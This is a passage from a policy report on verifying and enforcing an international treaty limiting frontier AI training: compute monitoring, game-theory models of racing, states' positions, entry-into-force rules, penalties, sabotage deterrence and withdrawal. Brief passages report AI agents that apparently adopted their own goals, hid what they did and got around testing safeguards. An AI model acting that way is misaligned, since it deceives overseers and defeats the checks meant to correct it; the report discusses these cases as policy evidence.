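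Scher and Thiergart cover much of the same ground but start from what governments would want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine. They rely more on physical access, arguing that governments could often make up for technology that does not exist yet by letting inspectors in to count chips and set up cameras. Baker and colleagues treat cameras, satellite images and searches for hidden sites as useful extras, because each is too limited or too easy to get around.

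The two reports also differ on scale. Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of chips for months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. The right threshold depends on the treaty. One of hundreds of thousands of chips would not work for MIRI's draft, which starts monitoring at 16 chips.

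Experience in arms control suggests combining remote monitoring with site inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that international bodies such as the IAEA use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of AI computing, with site inspections as a backup. It also acknowledges that the comparison between arms control and AI is imperfect, because AI chips, unlike sarin, have civilian uses such as training medical models.

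### Inspecting without stealing secrets

An inspector who could examine everything in a data centre could also steal the model. Weights, code and customers' data need much more protection than the location of the chips. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing locations when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

One remedy is to check this material in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. Each check could return only "pass" or "fail". Three hundred such answers contain 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, far too little to carry a model's weights.

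Some of the technology for checking compliance already works. Lawfare reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a demonstration with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the participants could inspect code in advance and then run it on data they kept private from one another. The technologies behind such demonstrations include confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to let only an agreed program read the data. But these participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, while American and Chinese inspectors would have to assume that the other side was trying to break the system.

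A bare "fail" also gives inspectors little to investigate. Human auditors could follow up a suspicious result, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might do this work and then have their memories wiped, although it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

The inspectors' equipment also poses a risk to the operator, since it could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, openly published designs that are the same for every party. Operators could take apart random samples of the devices. If chips need the inspectors' permission to run, whoever grants it could shut down a rival's data centres. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this risk but would also slow the response to a real breach.

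### Cost and preparation time

| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Could start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration of the hashing device | A small team of engineers for a few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secure processor added to existing AI chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
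| Full system of taps and sample checks | Target of weeks or months to install, at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1% | Cankaya's draft for MIRI |
| Replacing four million insecure chips | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The MIRI draft's numbers are untested design goals, and the $120 billion is just four million chips at $30,000 each. For the example run, 1% of the chip cost would be $9 million and 10% would be $90 million. Research funding has been closer to $9 million. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on secure processors attached to AI chips, and in 2025 announced an expected $2–10 million more for similar hardware mechanisms.

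In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods in their report needed years of research. Two years later, the technical work is still mostly designs and small prototypes, but researchers have begun to agree on what to build first. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, they mostly favour add-on devices in the data centre and a separate cluster for checking the results.

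The cost of monitoring could determine whether an agreement is possible. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of two rival countries and finds that they can sustain a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. If the supply of computing keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the level at which development was paused sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In Gan's calculations, cooperation can last until month 25.5 if both countries do matched safety research that each can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The inputs are too uncertain to justify such precise figures, but the general result is plausible and is a reason to spend money on cheaper monitoring before a pause begins.

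### What is harder to verify

Inspectors have a good chance of detecting a run like the example because it needs many chips in few places. Smaller runs leave weaker versions of the same traces, and if a run is spread over many sites, no single site may look unusual. Baker and colleagues think that only on-chip features and network taps might be precise enough to check small-scale use of a frontier model, and both are far from ready.

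Rules about how people use a model are also hard to verify because inspectors would need to know where every copy is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one heavily secured data centre and monitoring it closely, but this cannot work for models whose weights are already public.

When checking alignment, inspectors could compare hashes of a model's weights to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They could also confirm that nobody had altered the results. But these security measures would not make up for weaknesses in the alignment tests.

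Restrictions on algorithmic research would be the hardest to check, since a new training method may take up only a few pages of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says two things could help inspectors: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. A treaty body could monitor experiments on large clusters and stay in contact with those few experts. The paper also predicts that AI systems will take over much of this research, which would leave fewer people to interview, but those systems would need chips that inspectors could track. Inspectors would have nothing to measure until someone tests an idea on a computer, so before that point they would depend on interviews, insiders and intelligence.

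## Which states must join, and what each would gain or lose

Inspectors can work only where a government lets them in. A government will admit them if it expects to be better off inside the treaty than outside, which depends on which other states join and on how dangerous it thinks the race to build more capable AI is.

### How the danger changes the game

In a simple model, two states, A and B, can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. Any race also carries a probability *d* that humans lose control of the superintelligence, in which case each state loses 90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, both get 0. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

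If the danger is 2%, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8. The same arithmetic gives the other entries (A's payoff comes first).

| Danger 2% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −11.6, 8 |
| A races | 8, −11.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing if B holds back (8 instead of 0) and also if B races (−1.8 instead of −11.6). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −1.8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back.

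Now suppose the danger is 20% and nothing else changes.

| Danger 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. A now wants to race only if it expects B to race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of −26(1 − *p*) and racing has an expected payoff of −10*p* − 18(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 44%.

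The game changes when the danger reaches 10%, where 10 × (1 − *d*) equals 90 × *d*. Just above this threshold, trust has to be very high. At a danger of 12%, A would need to be 81% sure that B would hold back, so good inspections would matter a lot. The threshold also depends on the stakes. A government that rated the harm from losing control at 990 would prefer mutual restraint once the danger passed 1%, while one that valued victory at 90 would keep racing until the danger reached 50%.

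A state that expects to win has less reason to make a deal. Suppose A has a four-in-five chance of winning. At a danger of 2%, a race between the two is worth about 4 to A, compared with 0 from mutual restraint. A then gains nothing from a treaty, however well inspectors could enforce it. President Trump's public remarks fit this case. In September he said that the United States was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that it would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But at a danger of 20%, the same race would be worth about −13 to A, so even a confident leader should want a deal if it believes the danger is that high.

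The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. If Washington put the chance of disaster at 2% and Beijing put it at 20%, Washington would race, and Beijing would race because it expected Washington to. To avoid a race, both governments have to be worried, and each has to know that the other is.

The model leaves out the possibility that competition makes developers careless. If a second racer raised the danger from 20% to 30%, A would get −27 by joining the race and −26 by staying out, so it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

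### Who is indispensable

The United States and China train nearly all frontier models. A limit that bound only one of them would mostly help the other.

The states that control chip production come next. Taiwan has TSMC and the Netherlands has ASML. Two of the three companies that make the fast memory for AI chips are South Korean, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers need. Each of these governments can stop exports without a treaty, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Their leverage will shrink if China learns to make comparable chips.

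Many of them already work with the United States through Pax Silica, its initiative to make supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. Japan and South Korea were among the first members, and Norway's ambassador in Washington signed up in May 2026 (Norwegian Government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026)). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has attacked such "exclusive small circles". China would have good reason to distrust a treaty that relied on chip controls if American partners held all the controls.

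Taiwan raises a legal problem because it is not a UN member and Beijing would not accept it as a party. The IAEA has still inspected nuclear material in Taiwan since the island lost its seat in the early 1970s, under an arrangement that includes the United States. An AI treaty could allow inspections of Taiwanese chip factories under a similar arrangement, if Beijing agreed to overlook Taiwan's status.

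| State or group | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inspections in China; less danger from both countries' projects | Its lead, if the same ceiling applies to everyone |
| China | A stop to American advances that it may not be able to match | The chance to overtake; secrecy about its data centres |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Predictable export rules | Sales; for Taiwan, some of its importance to its allies |
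| Other rich states | Protection from accidents abroad | Not much, unless they host large data centres |
| Poorer states | Money, computing power and a say in the rules | Some benefits of better AI, or a long wait for them |

The United States and China would want different kinds of limits. An equal ceiling, like the one in MIRI's draft, would let the trailing country catch up. Freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to sign.

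### A small group or everyone

A small group of states can agree on a treaty quickly. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators needed less than two weeks in Moscow to finish the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments then opened it to all states, and more than 100 joined. France and China refused, and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

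Those who favour universal membership mainly argue that it is fairer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says only the UN represents the whole world. He noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. There is also a practical argument, because if only a small group of countries joined, developers could move to one outside it.

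Whether a treaty should start with few members or many depends on the duty it imposes. A limit on large training runs could start with the United States, China and the chip-producing states, then open to others before companies had time to relocate. Incident reporting needs wide membership from the start, since a runaway agent could cause damage anywhere. But membership helps a state only if it can act on warnings. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to figures a UN envoy cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

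### When the treaty becomes binding

In a stag hunt, a state mainly fears that it will be the only one to hold back. A treaty can reduce that fear by binding nobody until the states that matter have ratified it. Drafters have set this condition in very different ways.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months |
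| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

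The test ban can enter into force only after 44 listed states ratify it. The list covers the states that took part in the final negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor. Several nuclear-armed states, including China and Russia, insisted on a rule that would include India. India had already said that it would not sign, and it objected to a clause designed to put pressure on it. India blocked the text in Geneva, so other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. More than 170 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not, including the United States, China and India, as well as Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

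The more states a treaty requires, the less likely it is that all of them will ratify, even if each is favorably inclined. If each state has a 95% chance of ratifying, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all ratify is 90% for two states, 74% for six, and 10% for 44.

A weighted rule like Kyoto's names no states, but it can still give one state a veto. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17% of the relevant emissions. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union accepted terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

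A treaty limiting frontier training should probably enter into force only once the United States and China have ratified it, along with enough chip-producing states to cover a stated share of world chip output. Miotti's rule, which requires only any two states, would be far too loose. Drafters could also borrow from the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, which let a state waive the conditions for entry into force and accept its duties early. Most of the region did so long before the last holdouts joined.

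None of these rules can solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would still gain by cheating.

### Washington and Beijing

American officials object most strongly to an international body with power over AI. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times reported. Earlier in the year, the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

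This position is fairly new. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In 2025 it also voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI, as did Russia, Britain and France. According to the United Nations, a UN committee adopted that resolution by 118 votes to 9. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed a year later on a similar principle for major military actions in general. The United States may therefore object more to the UN as a forum than to the principle of human control.

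At home the administration relies on voluntary promises such as September's White House accord. The accord may make American companies more careful, but it gives China little reason to hold back, because Beijing cannot check whether the companies comply.

The two governments' September agreement was modest. They set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", so the two sides have yet to agree on a name for the technology. They also may not have agreed on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from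 US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

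China, unlike the United States, supports a role for the UN. Fu told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Consensus would give every state, including China, a veto. Xi has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai. He presented it to Asian and Pacific leaders in 2025 as a way to make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Beijing risks little by supporting international rules while Washington is blocking them, so these statements are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its own data centres.

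### The middle powers and the UN

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks developers for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

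The first 22 signatories of the appeal included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, whose government also wants the UN to consider a framework convention. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The appeal creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, but these states could not limit frontier development by themselves.

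Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation, and would help countries build their own safety institutions. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

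A vote the next day showed how easily the UN divides over AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions and a vote on 25 November. The Russian mission counted 42 abstentions and dated the vote to 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The earlier date looks right, because Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result before midnight that day in New York.

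The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise it, and calls for wider access. China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union said it tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on substance had begun, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft two months after proposing its own UN institution. The 57 votes against the draft are therefore a poor measure of opposition to international oversight, and the 79 votes for it do not measure support for limits on development. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

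### What could persuade a state to join

An AI treaty could offer its members access to the best models, much as the NPT offered non-nuclear states help with civil nuclear energy. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Allies would value this access, but some of the most advanced models are good at finding flaws in software, so sharing them could spread one of the dangers that a treaty is meant to contain.

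China would probably want advanced chips in return for joining. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting their sale (Rediff, 2026). More chips would let China train a forbidden model sooner if it left the treaty. Selling chips only to declared sites with monitoring equipment would reduce that risk and give Beijing a reason to accept the equipment.

**Shared benefits.** Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop and test AI, with an initial target of about $3 billion. That is more than four times what the ozone treaty's fund will have for the next three years, but no donor has come forward. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Money influences some governments, though a fund of this size would make no difference to the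 United States or China. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the next global dialogue.

French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wants the right to cut off a foreign model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small to impose that on an American company. The European Union, Canada and Australia might be able to if they acted together, but signing the Finnish and Norwegian appeal did not commit them to closing their markets, and their own businesses would suffer if a major developer left.

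**Security assurances.** A state that gives up a powerful technology wants to know that its rivals will not exploit its restraint. American alliances helped persuade West Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons. But such assurances can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. No outside power could protect the United States and China from each other, so each would have to rely on early warning of cheating and on its ability to resume development. Taiwan might need an explicit promise, since a halt to advanced chip production would remove one reason for other countries to defend it.

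### Could positions change quickly?

Most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that a binding limit is a long way off. The US government rejects the idea, and China has not said what it would accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even a president who wanted a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify one. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather use existing law against the companies, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

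However, governments have changed course quickly after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months, and to the Limited Test Ban Treaty within ten. In 2026, the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the Security Council meeting and the US-China agreement on an incident channel all came in the same week, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The appeal mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards, so the incidents clearly influenced its drafters. None of these steps restricted what anyone could build.

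In the model, an incident matters if it raises both governments' estimates of the danger. The UN scientific panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets out two readings of the July attack. One is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The other is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and hide what they do. A government that believes the first reading will want better isolation and see no reason to slow down. If it believes the other, its payoffs could shift from those in the first table to those in the second.

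An incident could also worsen relations between the United States and China if Beijing mistook a runaway American AI agent for an attack and did not believe the explanation sent through the incident channel.

Earlier work also did much to speed up the 1963 agreement. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they succeeded in Moscow partly because they left out underground tests, since they could not agree on how to inspect them. To act after a serious AI accident, governments would need a draft text and working verification tools before it happens.

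## Responding to breaches, withdrawal and outdated rules

Inspectors can report that a site has 30,000 undeclared chips, but governments have to decide whether that is a breach and what to do about it. At most stages, somebody can delay or stop the process.

### From suspicion to penalty

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a case begins when one party notifies another of a concern and sends a copy to the Executive Council. The case can then go through five steps.

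| Step | What happens | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The accused government explains itself | The accused government | 5 days |
| Inspection | A team visits the suspected site | The Council, by consensus | None for the decision, then 24 hours to open the site |
| Technical finding | Experts compile the evidence and may meet in closed session | The technical body, at the Council's request | None |
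| Political decision | The Council rules on whether there was a violation | The Council | None |
| Penalty | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or force | The Council, though member states carry out sanctions and force | None |

The draft gives a government five days to explain itself, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which much of this procedure is based. Even five days may be too slow for AI. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's training ceiling in about a day, so a government that took all five days could reach five times the ceiling before answering. A party can request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, but the Council has no deadline for deciding on the request.

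Political decisions have often taken much longer than technical ones. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited it in February 2003. The agency's board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.

### What a veto does

The Executive Council would at first have only the United States and China as members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The accused government must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

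A different version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It book website. It would have a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats but no veto. Smaller states would probably prefer this version, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China ratifying it.

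If one power used its veto in the two-member Council, the other would still be informed, because each would run its own verification programme and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. The veto would mainly prevent an official finding, leaving the other parties to decide whom to believe.

States can get around a veto, as they did over Syria, but doing so may achieve little. In 2017 investigators for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers. In 2021 they imposed a mild penalty for the use of nerve gas, suspending Syria's voting rights.

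Negotiators can also reverse the effect of a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI treaty could likewise let inspections and chip restrictions begin automatically unless the council agreed to stop them.

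### When the threat of a penalty works

Suppose cheating brings a state a gain of *G* if nobody detects it and a loss of *L* if somebody does, while complying brings 0. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so the state complies, when:

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 4 and *L* = 6, the probability of detection must exceed 40%. At 30%, cheating is worth 1 on average, and at 50% it is worth −1.

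This assumes that a penalty always follows detection. If a penalty follows only half the time, and an unpunished cheater keeps its gain, the probability of detection must exceed 80% to deter cheating. If a penalty follows less than 40% of the time, even certain detection will not deter it. Better sensors therefore do little to deter a government that can veto its own punishment, unless other states will punish it anyway.

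A decisive technological lead would make violations harder to deter. If superintelligence raised *G* to 94 and *L* stayed at 6, the required probability would rise to 94%. To bring it back to 40%, the other parties would need to impose a penalty of 141. The lead might also make the penalty smaller, because a state with far better AI could resist sanctions or defend itself against an attack. The other parties would also have to detect the project before it succeeded, because the prospect of being discovered afterwards might not deter anyone.

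Fear of losing control works in the other direction, as in the two-state game, because it lowers *G*.

Slow projects are also easier to deter, because inspectors have more chances to find them. If the overall chance of detection must reach 40%, inspectors need a 40% chance of finding a one-month training run that month. For a ten-month run, they need only about a 5% chance each month, though the run could use a tenth as many chips, which would make it harder to find.

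The calculation does not apply to accidents, in which no government chose to cheat. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a party that discovers a training run above the limit must stop it and report it. Governments would be more willing to do so if breaches they reported carried smaller penalties than breaches inspectors found.

### Evidence on whether treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) statistically combined earlier studies of treaties' effects in a meta-analysis, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the journal PNAS. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. A co-author told Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those studies provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

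Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit. Some treaties were associated with harm. For example, child labour tended to increase after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Hoffman reported in Democracy Without Borders that the effects appeared mostly when states signed, were smaller at ratification and were absent at entry into force.

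These results call for caution because states choose which treaties to join. A treaty may look effective because its members already intended to comply, or useless because repressive governments signed it for the praise. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of an earlier dispute, accepts that this selection bias is a problem but argues that treaties can both attract willing states and constrain them. The same bias could affect the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply.

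Some treaties are also very hard to test. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members to compare with members. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have reached varying results because so few countries have built nuclear weapons. A lack of measurable effect is therefore weak evidence that a treaty had no effect. The team's common scale also used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty, so a large study of a small effect can score higher than a small study of a large one.

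Poirier and Hoffman conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This seems too strong for agreements like an incident hotline, which costs little and might prevent one war in 50 years, but it is a fair warning about an AI treaty that relied on reporting alone to limit training.

### Chips, sanctions and force

Cutting off a state's chip supply would punish it and slow its forbidden work. The If Anyone Builds It version would by default approve sales of AI chips between parties and deny sales to anyone else, so a council could punish an offender by treating it as a non-party. But a government that already had 30,000 chips could finish its training run without buying more. The threat also works only on a country that can buy chips. The United States already restricts sales to China, so China would have little to lose unless the treaty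 first gave it access. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan and South Korea to act against the country that protects them.

Broader sanctions can hurt a country that makes its own chips, but they work slowly. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after sanctions had more than halved its oil exports. North Korea has built dozens of warheads under UN sanctions that began in 2006. Sanctions could therefore put pressure on a programme that lasted years, but would hardly affect a three-month training run. Sanctions on China or the United States would also do great damage to the countries imposing them.

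The strongest response in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a "protective action", which could be a cyber operation, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. One state could act alone on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory. The other parties would agree not to retaliate.

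The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, when a veto could presumably block any finding against the United States or China. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, and some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into its secret enrichment programme.

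Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider using force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. That may be true between parties to the treaty, but a nuclear-armed state outside it would not have agreed to tolerate an attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that, without a treaty, the threat of sabotage could deter a bid for dominance. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

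Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear domination if the project succeeded and catastrophe if its developers lost control. It would therefore try to disable the project, secretly at first, then with open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would try to build superintelligence. They say that they are describing how states would deter one another and are not advocating attacks.

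Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, so *L* in the deterrence condition is enormous. Sabotage destroys only a project, so *L* may be little more than the project's cost. If *G* is 94 and *L* is 6, sabotage would have to succeed more than 94% of the time to deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress that reliably. It also objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

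*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable standoff would require each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's projects. Both abilities could improve, but the paper leaves open whether the arrangement would last. If better security made projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

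Critics at RAND have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The article replies that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. That reply is persuasive only if the target is making such a bid, which is hard to confirm because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or serving customers.

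A treaty could remove some of this uncertainty. Inspectors could report on each side's projects, and a numerical limit would be a clearer red line than "dominance". Protective actions would then be a version of MAIM governed by treaty rules.

### Leaving the treaty

Parties can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, as would both versions of the draft AI treaty.

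When a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did, its general inspection agreement with the IAEA normally lapses too. Inspectors can then lose access to nuclear plants supplied from abroad for peaceful use. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment if this happens. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving.

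Scher and colleagues propose withdrawal terms that go further than any precedent they could readily find. During the notice year, the departing state would have to give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment as well as its large chip clusters. South Korea, for example, would have to dismantle much of its largest export industry to leave. A government leaving to build superintelligence would presumably refuse, but its refusal would at least warn the others. The departing state would remain subject to protective actions after it left.

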